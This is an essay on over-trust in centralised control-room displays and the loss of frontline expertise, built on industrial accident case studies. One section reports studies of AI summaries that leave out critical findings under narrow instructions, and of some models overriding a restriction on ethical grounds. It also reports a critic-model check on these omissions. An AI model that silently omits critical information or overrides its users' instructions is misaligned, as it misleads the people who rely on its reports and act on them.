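# Over-trust in centralised monitoring displays and the displacement of frontline expertise

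## How central monitoring works and who does it

Central monitoring means watching equipment, vehicles or patients from one room, on screens that summarise measurements and records from elsewhere. Railways, pipelines, power grids, refineries, ships and hospitals all use it in some form. The central display is the screen or wall of screens. The controller watches it and can give orders or operate equipment from it. Frontline workers are the people on site, such as train drivers, bedside nurses and the field operators who walk around tanks and pumps.

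Critics of central monitoring make two complaints. The first is over-trust, in which controllers trust the display beyond what it can reliably do in the situation at hand. The second is the displacement of frontline expertise, in which people who learned a site by working there lose authority, stop being present, get out of practice, or are no longer believed. Either complaint can be true without the other. Knowing what happens between a piece of equipment and the person who decides what to do about it helps explain why.

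### From the tank to the order

Caribbean Petroleum (CAPECO) ran a terminal in Bayamón, Puerto Rico, where large tanks were filled with gasoline from ships. It is a good example of central monitoring because the US Chemical Safety Board's *CAPECO Final Report* (2015), on a 2009 explosion there, describes the equipment in detail.

Nobody can see the height of the liquid through a tank's steel wall, so CAPECO measured it with a float and tape gauge. A sealed hollow float rests on the surface, and a metal tape runs from it to a motor that keeps the tape taut. When the liquid rises, the tape goes slack and the motor winds it in. The moving tape turns a dial on the side of the tank that shows the depth. In 2004 the company fitted these gauges with transmitter cards, which sent the depth to computers in the operators' office, the shift supervisor's office and the Planning Department.

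The software converted the fuel's depth to a volume using a strapping table, which lists the volume at each height for that particular tank. It also showed the flow rate and plotted the values over time. The time left until the tank is full is the remaining room divided by the net rate at which fuel is coming in.

The time a tank takes to fill depends heavily on the flow rate. Before the 2005 explosion at Buncefield, an oil depot in Hertfordshire, the flow in one incoming pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the control-room supervisors knowing, according to *Buncefield*, the official account by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates Britain's major-hazard sites. A tank with room for another 900 cubic metres would fill in about 98 minutes at the lower rate and 60 minutes at the higher one.

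Bigger networks run the same chain through a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, a computer system that collects and displays information about a distant facility and may be able to send commands to it. The controller usually sees mimics (diagrams of the plant with live values on them), a list of alarms and charts of how key values have changed. The display may show less at once than one would expect. Buncefield's supervisors had a single screen for the tank gauges and could fully view only one tank at a time, so they often had three or four windows stacked behind each other.

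Alarms are meant to spare the controller from having to watch the displays constantly. Buncefield's gauging system had three alarms for a rising tank level: a "user high" that the supervisor could set, a "high" below the tank's maximum working level, and a "high-high" above that. The eight supervisors each used these alarms differently, and sometimes let the level rise past the "high" alarm. A separate switch set above all three, with its own sensor, was supposed to sound a final alarm and close the incoming valves automatically.

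Operator error rates are one reason for having such a switch. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, typically assumes that an operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten when a well-designed system requires it. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, one in a hundred may be achievable. If an operator fails one time in ten and the automatic switch fails one time in a hundred, both would fail together once in a thousand demands, but only if the two failures are independent.

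Once controllers decide to act, they can sometimes close a valve from the console, but often they have to ask someone else to do it. Buncefield's control room had an emergency shutdown button for only one of its three incoming pipelines. Unless the automatic switch tripped, staff had to stop the other two in an emergency by telephoning another terminal or setting off a manual call point on the neighbouring site. At CAPECO, field operators opened and closed the valves by hand and kept in touch with the shift supervisor by radio.

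Any of these links can fail, and a reading can mislead in several ways even when none has obviously broken. The eCFR's *Control room management*, the section of the US federal code on pipeline control rooms, therefore requires companies to physically check the display against the field equipment, point by point, whenever they add or move equipment or make other changes that affect safety. PHMSA's *Control Room Management Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2018), from the US pipeline safety regulator, extends this requirement to cases where only the display has changed.

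### The controller and the frontline worker

In the same body of law, the eCFR's *Transportation of Hazardous Liquids by Pipeline* defines a controller as a qualified person who remotely monitors and controls safety-related operations through SCADA from a control room, and who has authority and accountability for them. If someone in the control room watches the screen and phones a technician to turn a valve, PHMSA counts the caller as a controller, but not the technician. The job therefore consists of a duty to monitor and the authority to start corrective action, even if someone else carries it out.

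A controller's main advantage is a broad view. They can compare tanks a mile apart, look back over the last six hours, and notice that one tank is filling faster than it should, but they cannot smell anything at the tanks. They also spend a lot of time waiting. *Managing the unexpected* (2025), a study of operators in process plants, identifies extended periods of monitoring as a new challenge in the more automated plants.

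Frontline workers have the opposite strengths. At CAPECO, the tank farm operator recorded levels every hour from the side gauge or the office computer. Operators often ignored the computer because the transmitters were frequently out of service, and on the night of the accident the transmitter on Tank 409 was sending no data. At midnight the operator set off to check that tank. Before reaching it, he saw a cloud of vapour and smelled gasoline, and he contacted the dock operator to stop the flow from the ship. He and his colleagues then felt the air turn cool as the fog condensed on their hands, although the temperature that night was 79°F.

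This is partly a case of human senses outperforming instruments, but the men could neither see nor hear the fuel pouring from the tank's vents, because the tank farm was dark and they were on lower ground some distance away. The hourly walk was also a limited check. The side gauge and the computer both took their level from the same float, so reading the gauge did not give an operator an independent measurement. The smell of gasoline did not depend on the float, but it reached him only after the tank had overflowed.

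Companies know that rounds pick up more than numbers. *The Connected Worker* (2021), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, points out that staff still walk rounds even though control rooms have digital readouts, and that the walks expose them to sights, smells and sounds that can signal trouble. US law also requires pipeline companies to have their field staff contact the control room in an emergency, or when they make a change that affects it. Controllers are therefore supposed to hear what frontline workers notice, but they may not give it any weight.

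### Four kinds of room

A local control room serves one site, so its staff can, in principle, go and look at the equipment themselves. Under US pipeline rules, they do not count as controllers if they only operate equipment inside the station's fence, although they may use much the same screens and do much the same work.

Staff at a remote operations centre monitor places they cannot walk to. When Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's rail infrastructure, renewed about six miles of signalling at Middlesbrough, it moved control from two nineteenth-century signal boxes to a centre in York. Each signaller did 72 hours of training and visited the old Middlesbrough box before the switch, according to Rail UK's *Railway signals in Middlesbrough now controlled from York after successful reliability upgrade*. The visit made sense because *Command, Control and Signalling* (2025), from Britain's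 rail regulator, ORR, lists the loss of a signaller's geographical knowledge of level crossings among the risks of such moves.

A management dashboard can show the same data to people who have no duty to act on it. PHMSA would not normally consider business or maintenance staff to be controllers if they watch a pipeline's status for non-operational purposes, but such staff may still have a lot of influence. CAPECO's Planning Department received the same tank levels as the operators, chose which tank to fill, and calculated how long filling should take. Contracts let the ship charge extra if unloading ran late, so the planners could put an operation under time pressure from their desks, although they were not responsible for stopping the flow.

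The hospital command centre is the newest of these rooms and the least like an industrial control room. Bradford Royal Infirmary in northern England opened one in 2019. *Evaluating the safety and patient impacts of an artificial intelligence command centre* (McInerney, McCrorie and colleagues, 2022) describes its display screens, known as "tiles". Some tiles summarise information directly from hospital computer systems, while others interpret it, such as one that highlights patients at high risk of a poor outcome. The researchers doubt that the industrial model fits hospitals well, because care extends beyond the hospital's walls, the "system" consists of people, and demand from patients drives the work, whereas a power station pushes out supply. The data also reach the screen differently, since staff type some of them into patients' records, and so a frontline worker in Bradford often does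 the job of a sensor.

### Why the watching moved to the centre

Saving money is the best-documented reason for centralising control. Network Rail Consulting's *Operating strategy*, from about 2013, set out a plan to replace about 800 signal boxes with 12 centres over 15 years, cut the frontline operations workforce from 5,600 to fewer than 1,500, and save £250 million a year. The old boxes were expensive because each signaller worked only a few levers. *Wholesale closure of almost every signal box on the network*, an article in the trade magazine Rail Engineer, reported that small boxes accounted for 49% of operating costs but only 18% of the network's control. If those figures are right, each unit of control cost more than four times as much in the small boxes as elsewhere. By July 2025 the twelve centres controlled a significant portion of the main line, but ORR understood that Network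 Rail had stopped short of moving everything to them.

The cost savings from centralisation come from cutting jobs, which a company leaves out when it describes centralisation purely as a safety measure. But there are other, genuine reasons to centralise.

Networks need coordination. Network Rail attributed 60% of all delay to "reactionary" delay, which spreads when one late train holds up others, and a signaller who can see only a few miles of track is badly placed to contain it. The supervisors at Buncefield needed more central information than they had. They had no access to the SCADA data for two of their three pipelines, so they could not see directly whether fuel was flowing or how fast.

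Remote monitoring also protects people, because they don't have to stand beside a tank of gasoline to take a reading. CAPECO's operator was walking towards a vapour cloud that eventually covered 107 acres and ignited at 12:23 a.m.

A shortage of specialists is a plausible reason to centralise monitoring, though the evidence for it is thinner. ABB's *The Control Room Levels Up* describes an ageing oil and gas workforce, and operators who now supervise more of the process in less depth and can call on experts elsewhere by video. ABB sells control-room equipment, so it has an interest in the remedy. Its observation that operators now work in less depth is more striking because it comes from a vendor.

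### Where AI comes in

For decades, software has processed sensor readings before controllers see them, and much of it is not AI. The alarm filtering that HSE describes uses fixed rules to group related alarms, silence the "high" alarm once the "high-high" alarm has gone off, and drop alarms from equipment that is out of service. The railway's newer tools may or may not use machine learning. Remote condition monitoring predicts when signalling equipment will fail so that engineers can repair it first, and traffic management software finds where trains will get in each other's way and proposes alternatives.

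AI has been proposed or used for sensing, for display and for advising controllers. An ABB trade article, *Process Operation 4.0* (2017), predicted that cheap sensors with image recognition and vibration monitoring could increasingly replace human sensing, and that one operator could take on ever larger sections of a plant. Bradford's predictive models turn patient records into metrics for the display tiles. In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (2024), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues tested 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, on a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 possible alarms. One group had an AI system that suggested procedures. Many in that group preferred the ordinary on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when time was short. When the two sources seemed to conflict, participants gave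 up on the AI. Students with an hour's training are poor stand-ins for veteran controllers, but the result is a reason not to assume that people always rely on the advice a screen offers.

### Two claims that can come apart

In an invented case of over-trust, a refinery controller on the night shift has a screen showing a tank at 71% and steady. He knows the gauge on that tank has stuck three times this month. It has stuck again, and the tank is nearly full. A field operator with twenty years on the site is on duty a few hundred metres away, and she is allowed to stop any transfer without asking permission. The controller does not radio her, because the screen looks fine. Her authority, skill and standing with her colleagues have not changed, and the error is entirely that he relied too much on the gauge.

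A company can displace frontline expertise even when nobody over-trusts its displays. In an invented example, a pipeline company installs excellent new gauges and moves its control room to a city 200 kilometres away. The controllers are right to rely on the gauges. The company ends the hourly rounds because they no longer find any problems. Three years later the field crew has gone from six people to two, and neither has ever closed the main inlet valve by hand. One of them phones in to say that a pump sounds wrong. The controller sees a normal vibration reading and moves on, and the pump is in fact fine. The crew has still lost presence, practice and some of its credibility, and the company may one day want those back. The trade may also have been sensible, depending on what the crew knew that the gauges do not measure.

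A more reliable gauge would have solved the refinery's problem, but at the pipeline company the rounds stopped because the gauges were reliable. Over-trust and displacement also require different evidence. To show over-trust, a researcher has to compare how far controllers rely on a display with how often it is right. To show displacement, a researcher has to compare what frontline workers could decide and do, and how seriously others took them, before and after the display arrived.

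## What a display reports and what it leaves out

Each number, colour or light on a central display represents a condition in the plant. A controller who sees "Tank 12: 71%" will normally take it to mean that the liquid in Tank 12 is at 71% of its working height right now. But the number shows only that one instrument sent a signal at some time in the past and that software converted it to 71. The difference usually doesn't matter, because the instrument works and the signal is two seconds old, but the reading can mislead in at least five ways.

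A light or label may show a command instead of its result. A control system records the signal it sent to a valve, but it needs a separate sensor on the valve to detect whether the valve moved.

The sensor may be wrong, or the true value may be outside its range. A kitchen thermometer that stops at 100°C can't show whether the oil is at 110°C or 200°C. Some instruments are worse, because they give an ordinary reading when the true value is out of range.

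The data on a display may be old. If a transmitter's link fails and the software keeps the last value, say 71%, on the screen, the display looks the same as it would if the measurement were holding steady at 71%.

A threshold or an average may hide a trend. An alarm set to sound at 200°F gives no warning as the temperature climbs from 40°F to 199°F. An average can take even longer to show a change. If a tank's temperature has been steady all day and then rises by 30 degrees in the last hour, its 24-hour average goes up by less than one degree.

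Finally, the display may lack a measurement, as it did for the flow in two of Buncefield's three pipelines. Even if every value on the screen was correct, the supervisors could not have learned from the display what was in those pipes.

### What silence means

Alarms add a further problem, because they are silent most of the time and operators cannot tell from the silence alone what it means. A high-level alarm may be silent because the level is fine, because the switch has jammed, or because the computer behind the alarm has stopped, as happened at an Ohio utility before the 2003 blackout.

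The more likely an alarm is to be dead, the less its silence should reassure a controller. Suppose that, before considering the alarm, a controller puts the chance that a tank is too full at 1 in 100. If the alarm fails to sound one time in 100 when it should, silence cuts the chance to about 1 in 10,000. If it fails half the time, silence only cuts the chance to about 1 in 200. If the alarm is certainly dead, the chance stays at 1 in 100. A controller who doesn't know when anyone last tested the alarm can't tell which of these cases applies.

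### Three Mile Island: a light for the signal

On March 28, 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to let off pressure and then stuck open. The valve was on the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the control-room light for the valve showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close it. Operators thought the valve was shut, and cooling water escaped for about two hours and 22 minutes until they closed a second valve downstream.

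The plant had added the light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier, but the light could not show that the valve was stuck.

BTW Media's *Three Mile Island control room instrumentation accountability* lists other signs that were available: a drain pipe that was hotter than normal, rising radiation in the containment building, a sump filling with water and falling pressure in the cooling system. The controllers had to put these together themselves because no instrument directly showed how much water was left around the reactor core.

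The operators relied on the rising water level in the pressurizer. Normally a high level there means the system has plenty of water. But as the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system boiled, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level could rise while the total amount of water fell. The operators had learned in training to avoid filling the pressurizer completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling water.

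The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island did not accept "operator error" as the fundamental cause. It agreed that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it found that they had never had specific training on the dangers of water boiling in the core. With a light showing the valve's true position, they would probably have stopped the leak much sooner. But better-trained operators might have found the leak even with the existing light, so the accident doesn't clearly show what one bad indicator can do on its own.

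### Texas City: a falling level in a filling tower

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on March 23, 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. It began with a 170-foot distillation tower that operators were restarting after a month of maintenance. The tower's level transmitter covered a five-foot span within the bottom nine feet. A reading of 100% therefore meant about nine feet of liquid, and the transmitter could not correctly measure any level above that.

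The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) compares the readings with the levels that investigators later calculated:

| Time | Reading on the display | Level the reading implied | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night shift | 99% | 8.95 ft | 13.3 ft |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8 ft | 140 ft |
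| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

The instrument's level reading was based on the buoyant force on a weight hanging in the liquid. Once liquid covered the weight completely, the force depended only on the liquid's density. The furnace was heating the liquid and making it less dense, so the reading fell. The transmitter's calibration was also wrong for that liquid at operating temperature.

The controller found the falling level reading especially convincing because, in his experience, the level dropped as the tower warmed up. He also thought the tower was safe as long as the reading stayed within the transmitter's range. Earlier startups had given him little reason to think otherwise, since the liquid had risen above that range in 15 of the previous 19 without an explosion.

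The tower had a second high-level alarm, with its own switch, which should have sounded at a level equivalent to 78% on the transmitter. Worn parts had jammed the switch, so the alarm stayed silent all night while the transmitter read up to 99%. Nobody noticed the contradiction because the operators didn't know the alarm's trigger point. The next day, the controller took the alarm's silence as confirmation that the level had dropped.

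The same thing happened minutes before the explosion. At 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled out of the top of the tower, the pressure rose sharply and three relief valves opened into a blowdown drum, a vessel meant to catch such releases. The controller radioed that the drum's high-level alarm had not sounded, and the crew concluded that trapped gas or a lack of returning liquid was causing the pressure. This alarm had failed too, because its float was damaged.

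The display held enough information to expose the false level. At 10:10 a.m. it showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. The outflow figure was wrong, because the outlet valve was shut and probably nothing was leaving. Even at face value, though, the two figures meant the tower was gaining about 28,000 gallons an hour. The tower held 154,800 gallons when full, so the liquid should have been rising by roughly 30 feet an hour. The two flow readings were on different screens, and the software did not calculate the difference.

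The controller trusted a level reading from a transmitter that operations staff had already reported as inaccurate. Supervisors had put off the repair until after the startup, and a supervisor had told technicians to stop checking the critical alarms because there was no time. The display did not show the plant's record of complaints about the transmitter, and the people running the startup that day did not know that the level was false.

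### East Palestine: a bearing below the threshold

Unlike the incorrect reading at Texas City, the readings on the railway through East Palestine, Ohio, changed in the right direction, but the alarm rules applied to each one separately.

Railways place hot bearing detectors beside the track to measure the temperature of each wheel bearing as a train passes. An overheating bearing can fail and derail the train. On February 3, 2023 a Norfolk Southern freight train passed ten of these detectors before reaching East Palestine, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report HQ 2023 1813* (2024).

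The National Transportation Safety Board also investigated, and published the last three temperature readings for the bearing that failed. The bearing was 38°F above the outside air temperature at the first reading, 103°F above it about 11 miles later at Salem, and 253°F above it about 19 miles after that at East Palestine.

Norfolk Southern's rules required a crew to stop and inspect a bearing that was between 170°F and 200°F hotter than the outside air, or at least 115°F hotter than the other bearing on the same axle. If a bearing was more than 200°F hotter than the outside air, the alarm was critical and the crew had to remove the car from the train. The Salem reading was below all of these thresholds.

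The trend looked worse than the Salem reading alone. The bearing had gained 65 degrees in about 11 miles, or about six degrees a mile. At that rate it would have reached about 218°F by East Palestine, above the critical limit. The journey from Salem takes about 25 minutes at 47 miles an hour, the train's speed shortly before the derailment, so someone who plotted the two readings when the train passed Salem would have had time to call it.

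Norfolk Southern's central desk received the detectors' readings, but the crew heard only what a detector announced over the radio or what someone at the desk passed on, so they had no warning at Salem. When the East Palestine detector broadcast an instruction to stop, the engineer was already braking and braked harder, but the bearing failed before the train could stop safely. According to Progressive Railroading, the Federal Railroad Administration said that the company's procedures, and inadequate staffing for passing detector information to crews, may have contributed to the accident.

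This criticism relies partly on hindsight. A straight line through two points is a crude forecast, and if the desk called every train with a warming bearing, many trains would stop unnecessarily. The value of a trend-based rule depends on how many healthy bearings also gain 65 degrees in 11 miles, which can't be determined from the accident. The accident does show that lowering the alarm point slightly would not have helped at Salem. The regulator had not set any of these limits. As of 2024, it regulated how railways installed, ran and maintained the detectors only if they were connected to the signalling system.

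### Summaries written by AI

An AI-written summary adds another stage at which information can be lost. Even if the instruments are right and the record is complete, the model may leave an important item out of the summary people read.

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, tested for this by giving models the same information with different instructions. The main experiment used 64 invented radiology cases, each describing a lung nodule and an unrelated dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung pressing on the heart. Four models received each case with three different instructions: to report everything clinically significant, to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, and to report only the nodule.

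With the open instruction, the models reported the dangerous finding almost every time. When asked for the nodule work-up, GPT-4o reported the finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. Under the strict order, none of them reported it. Shin counted an omission only where the same model had reported the finding under the open instruction, so a model's inability to recognise the danger can't explain the omissions.

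The omissions are more worrying in the ordinary work-up than under the strict order, where the model was told to mention nothing else. Someone who asks a colleague for a detailed look at a nodule still expects to hear about a collapsed lung. The OpenAI models completed about nine in ten of these ordinary work-ups but left out the dangerous finding in about four in five cases, so a reader who checked only whether the model had answered the question would have been satisfied.

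More capable models did not reliably do better. In a smaller test on 24 cases, GPT-5 omitted the finding from every valid answer under both narrow instructions, although the work-up request yielded only nine valid pairs of answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro included the finding in at most 9% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.8 included it in 83% to 96%. Some of Claude's answers cited ethical grounds for ignoring the restriction. Shin ran these tests in June 2026, and the rates may well differ for newer models.

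The length of the answers also had some effect. When Shin asked a single question about the nodule, answers averaged 189 characters, compared with 1,770 for the open instruction, and almost none mentioned the dangerous finding. As Shin added questions and the answers grew longer, the Anthropic models began to mention it again, but the OpenAI models did not.

These were text descriptions built from templates, and no controller was involved. Two of the tested models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, also judged the answers. A parallel set of 36 driving scenes showed a weaker effect, apparently because the hazards were more obvious. The exact percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to a refinery. But a request for "a two-line status of the compressor" is narrow and calls for a short answer, and both features went with omissions in the experiment. If the summary of the compressor doesn't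 mention the tower, that is weak evidence that the tower is fine.

Companies that want AI summaries in control rooms should therefore test for omissions directly. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), which examines AI answers to mental health questions, recommends treating omission as a primary safety outcome. It also finds that failures are more likely when a prompt contains complex information or strong emotion, and plant emergencies tend to involve both.

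The choice of score matters too, because a plant manager would want to know both how many tasks ever lead to an unsafe action and how often that happens within a task. *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that must act while critical evidence is missing, measures the two separately across its 300 tasks. An agent that acted unsafely once in twenty runs of every task would score 5% on frequency and 100% on tasks affected.

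### Making a bad reading visible

The usual remedy for an unreliable reading is a second, independent measurement, but poor maintenance can easily undermine that independence, as it did at Texas City. The tower had a transmitter, a separate alarm switch and a sight glass, which is a window for seeing the level directly. All three were poorly maintained. The sight glass, which technicians needed to calibrate the transmitter properly, had been too dirty to read for years. An earlier safety review had cited the transmitter and alarm as reasons why overfilling the tower was not a credible scenario, yet BP did not list them as safety-critical instruments.

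A second measurement is more useful when it depends on different equipment. For example, comparing the flow into a tower with the flow out checks the level without using the level gauge. After a 1994 explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, HSE recommended that control systems give an overview of the process and, where appropriate, show the balance between these flows. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the Texas City display did neither in 2005. A sensor on a valve itself provides a similar check, and U.S. nuclear regulators required such sensors for relief valves after the Three Mile Island accident.

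Showing the age and quality of data can expose a frozen reading. Software can put a time beside each value, turn the value grey when updates stop, and mark it as doubtful when it conflicts with other data, as when a tank level stays flat while fuel is flowing in. A time stamp would not have helped at Texas City, where the level on the screen was false but up to date.

Engineers can add a heartbeat to an alarm system, which is a signal that the system sends every few seconds. A mark on the screen changes if the signal stops. This helps the controller tell whether an absence of alarms means that all is well or that the alarm system has failed. But a heartbeat from the alarm computer only shows that the computer and its connection are working. It wouldn't detect a jammed switch at the top of a tank.

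Finding that fault takes a physical test that resembles the real event. At Texas City, technicians often tested the blowdown drum's alarm by pushing its float up with a rod. The alarm could pass this test even if the float was too damaged to rise properly in liquid.

The case for these measures rests largely on engineering logic and accidents where they were missing. An accident report can show that a flow balance would have contradicted the level reading, but not whether a busy controller would have acted on the contradiction or how often the same warning would appear on a normal day.

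Shin tested one remedy, although it applies only to AI summaries. Shin gave a second model, called a critic, both the original case and the first model's report, and had it flag any critical finding the report had left out. The first model had omitted the dangerous finding in all 24 cases that had one, and the critic caught every omission. In another 24 cases with nothing dangerous, the critic raised three false alerts.

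That is a good result, but the false alerts would add up. If a control room produced 1,000 summaries and ten of them left out something critical, then at the experiment's rates the critic would catch all ten and raise about 124 false alerts. Only one alert in 13 would be real. The critic might still be worth using if each alert takes a few seconds to check. It also depends on the original record. If the record shows 78% when the tower is full, both models will start from the same false level.

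### The view from the site is partial too

A defender of central displays could correctly object that everybody works from partial signs, including the person standing next to the equipment. The outside operators at Texas City did not hear the relief valves open. The noise normally comes from escaping vapour, and liquid would have been much quieter. At East Palestine the crew were in the locomotive, more than 20 cars ahead of the bad bearing. For many purposes a good transmitter works better than a person on the spot.

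The objection works less well as a defence of displays that hide their own gaps. Someone in a dark tank farm knows it is dark and can fetch a torch, but a controller looking at a false 78% has no such cue. The same difference appears between the two failed level instruments at Texas City. The sight glass was visibly dirty, and the controller, who knew this, didn't ask the outside crew to read it. The transmitter gave a believable but wrong number, and he relied on it.

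Having more people look at the same display does little to help. The lead operator at Texas City had more than nine years' experience, mostly at the control board, and was following the startup from a smaller control room beside the unit. His computer showed the same data as the one in the central room, so he and the experienced operator there had only one measurement of the level between them.

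## Situation awareness at a distance

A correct reading on a screen is of little use until somebody notices it and works out what it means. Situation awareness means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The engineer Mica Endsley, who wrote the most widely used definition, calls these three levels perception, comprehension and projection.

When a ship's engineer sees that the engine's cooling water is hotter than usual, that is perception. The cause may be a fault or, as *Advancing maritime technology* (2024) points out, warmer seawater. Telling the two apart is comprehension, and usually takes a second reading. Working out whether the engine will overheat in the next hour is projection.

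Someone can succeed at one level of situation awareness and fail at the next. An operator at Texas City could have read both flow figures correctly and still not realised that the tower was filling.

### Freezing the simulation

In Endsley's method for measuring situation awareness, researchers freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask the operator what was going on. They then compare the answers with the true state of the simulated plant.

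*Advancing maritime technology* used this method with 16 marine engineers, who monitored a simulated engine room as they might from a control centre on shore. Each run lasted nine and a half minutes and included three freezes. The first came after at least three minutes, so that the engineers had time to form a picture of the engine room's state. Perception questions asked for a value, such as the temperature of the air leaving a cooler, and offered four answers. Comprehension questions asked for a yes or no on whether a system, such as the cylinder cooling, was working adequately. Guessing alone would give about 25% correct answers on the perception questions and 50% on the comprehension questions, so the raw scores for the two levels can't be compared directly. The researchers didn't test projection, partly because of the limits of their simulator.

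The freeze also makes the test depend on memory. In a real control room, someone who has forgotten a temperature can check it again, and knowing where to look may matter more than remembering the number.

An easier method is to ask people to rate themselves. The short form of the Situation Awareness Rating Technique has three seven-point scales: how much attention the task demanded, how much the person supplied, and how well they understood the situation. The score is understanding minus the difference between demand and supply, so someone who rates their understanding at 6, the demand at 5 and their supply at 4 scores 6 − (5 − 4) = 5. The weakness of this method is that a person who is confidently wrong will score well. The Texas City controller, for example, had an explanation for the falling level and might have rated his understanding at 6.

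### Out of the loop

Much of the concern about situation awareness comes from automation. A person who has been watching an automated process is often slow to understand it or take over when the automation fails. Researchers call this being out of the loop.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested the idea with a navigation task. An expert system (software that applies programmed rules to reach a decision) did some or all of the work and then failed. People with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system was working.

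Endsley and Kiris considered several possible causes. People might stop paying attention, or trust the system too much (complacency). They might get less feedback than they would from doing the task by hand. Or they might process the same information less deeply, because they were only checking someone else's decisions. Endsley and Kiris concluded that this last cause, the shift from active to passive processing, was the most likely. If they are right, telling controllers to watch more carefully will have limited effect, because even a diligent watcher understands less than someone who has to make the decisions.

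*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 whose engine gradually lost power while the autopilot used the rudder to compensate. This kept the plane flying normally and removed the symptom that would have alerted the pilot. The pilot didn't notice the problem until the autopilot could no longer cope, and the jet fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

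They proposed a remedy in which the person and the computer share the work. They divided control into four jobs: monitoring, coming up with options, choosing one and carrying it out. Assigning these jobs in different ways produced ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. Thirty university students then tried to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen.

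The students dealt with the most boxes when the computer helped carry out actions but left the planning to them. They dealt with fewer when they and the computer came up with strategies together. But students working entirely by hand let the most boxes reach the centre, so the experiment doesn't support a general preference for manual control.

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found that people benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, but only while it worked. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* reports somewhat mixed results from the few systematic studies of how much to automate. Shared control is therefore a reasonable idea, but the best way to divide the work between people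 and computers is not well established.

Andersson (2010), in *A Conceptual Model for Analysis of Automation Usability Problems*, found similar problems among turbine operators at Swedish nuclear plants. The operators could start a turbine automatically, one step at a time, or manually. Andersson linked their fading manual skills to a lack of practice in training and on the job.

None of this research is about distance itself. A controller who decides when to open each valve is in the loop even from 200 kilometres away, while a pilot can be out of the loop in the aircraft. Moving a control room does not by itself make controllers passive, but they may become so if the company also automates more of their work or gives each controller so many sites that they only have time to check them.

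### What controllers do when nothing is wrong

The classic picture of monitoring comes from an experiment by Mackworth, published in 1950, in which people watched a clock hand for occasional skips. Their performance dropped sharply after about half an hour, as Arholm (2019) recounts in *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*. If monitoring a plant were like that, operators could not do it well for an eight-hour shift.

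At two nuclear plants, control room operators' work was closer to solving problems than to waiting for a signal. *Operator monitoring during normal operations* reports more than 200 hours of observing and interviewing 27 operators there. According to Roth in *Finishing the Interface Design*, both plants were in Canada, and one had a slightly more computerised control room than the other.

Mumaw, Roth and colleagues (2000) explain why in a fuller account of this research, *There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant than meets the eye*. The panel was full of changes and unusual indications, and the operators had to find the few that mattered, rather than spot one faint abnormality on an otherwise quiet panel. They also had help from field staff, who could go and look at the equipment.

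Operators adapted the control room to make monitoring easier. They got rid of meaningless changes, made important information stand out and created indications that the designers had not intended. Roth calls this "finishing the design". For example, an operator who is draining a tank might move an alarm limit so that the alarm sounds when the tank is nearly empty. The alarm works as a reminder, so the operator can think about something else.

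These adaptations can cause trouble if colleagues don't know about them. At Buncefield, supervisors used the tank alarms in different ways, so someone taking over a shift might easily have misread what an alarm meant.

Newer technology changes the work without making it passive. In a plant with more automation and more computer displays, researchers observed 11 operators for about 88 hours in total. *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations* describes how the operators managed their workload to avoid being overwhelmed. They also needed to know more about the interface. Each dial on an old panel has a fixed place where an operator can see it by turning their head, but on a computer they may have to remember which screen it is on and open it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission found evidence that this extra work of finding and arranging screens can take attention away from the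 plant and make operators worse at their main job.

The field studies and the laboratory experiments are more compatible than they first appear. Endsley and Kiris attribute the loss of awareness to passivity, and experienced operators seem to make an effort to avoid being passive. But the field studies describe how operators monitor mostly during normal operations, so they can't show how often these habits cause someone to miss a fault.

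### Overhearing a colleague

The nuclear studies are mainly about people and their instruments. Heath and Luff's *Collaboration and control* (1992) is about how people in London Underground control rooms kept one another informed, often without speaking to each other directly.

The line controller, who managed the trains, sat close to an information assistant, who made announcements to passengers. When the controller changed a train's route, the assistant often overheard the phone call to the driver and announced the change without being asked. Each listened to the other while doing their own job. They also made their own work easier to follow, for instance by raising their voice or staring noticeably at a display. AcaWiki's *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design*, a summary of related work by the same researchers, describes this as "surreptitious monitoring".

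Overhearing has an advantage over sending messages, because the speaker doesn't have to know who needs the information. A controller on the phone to a driver may not realise that a colleague is about to announce the wrong platform, but the colleague can hear the call and stop. If the two work in different buildings, the controller has to think to tell the colleague and find time to do so, probably just when both are busiest.

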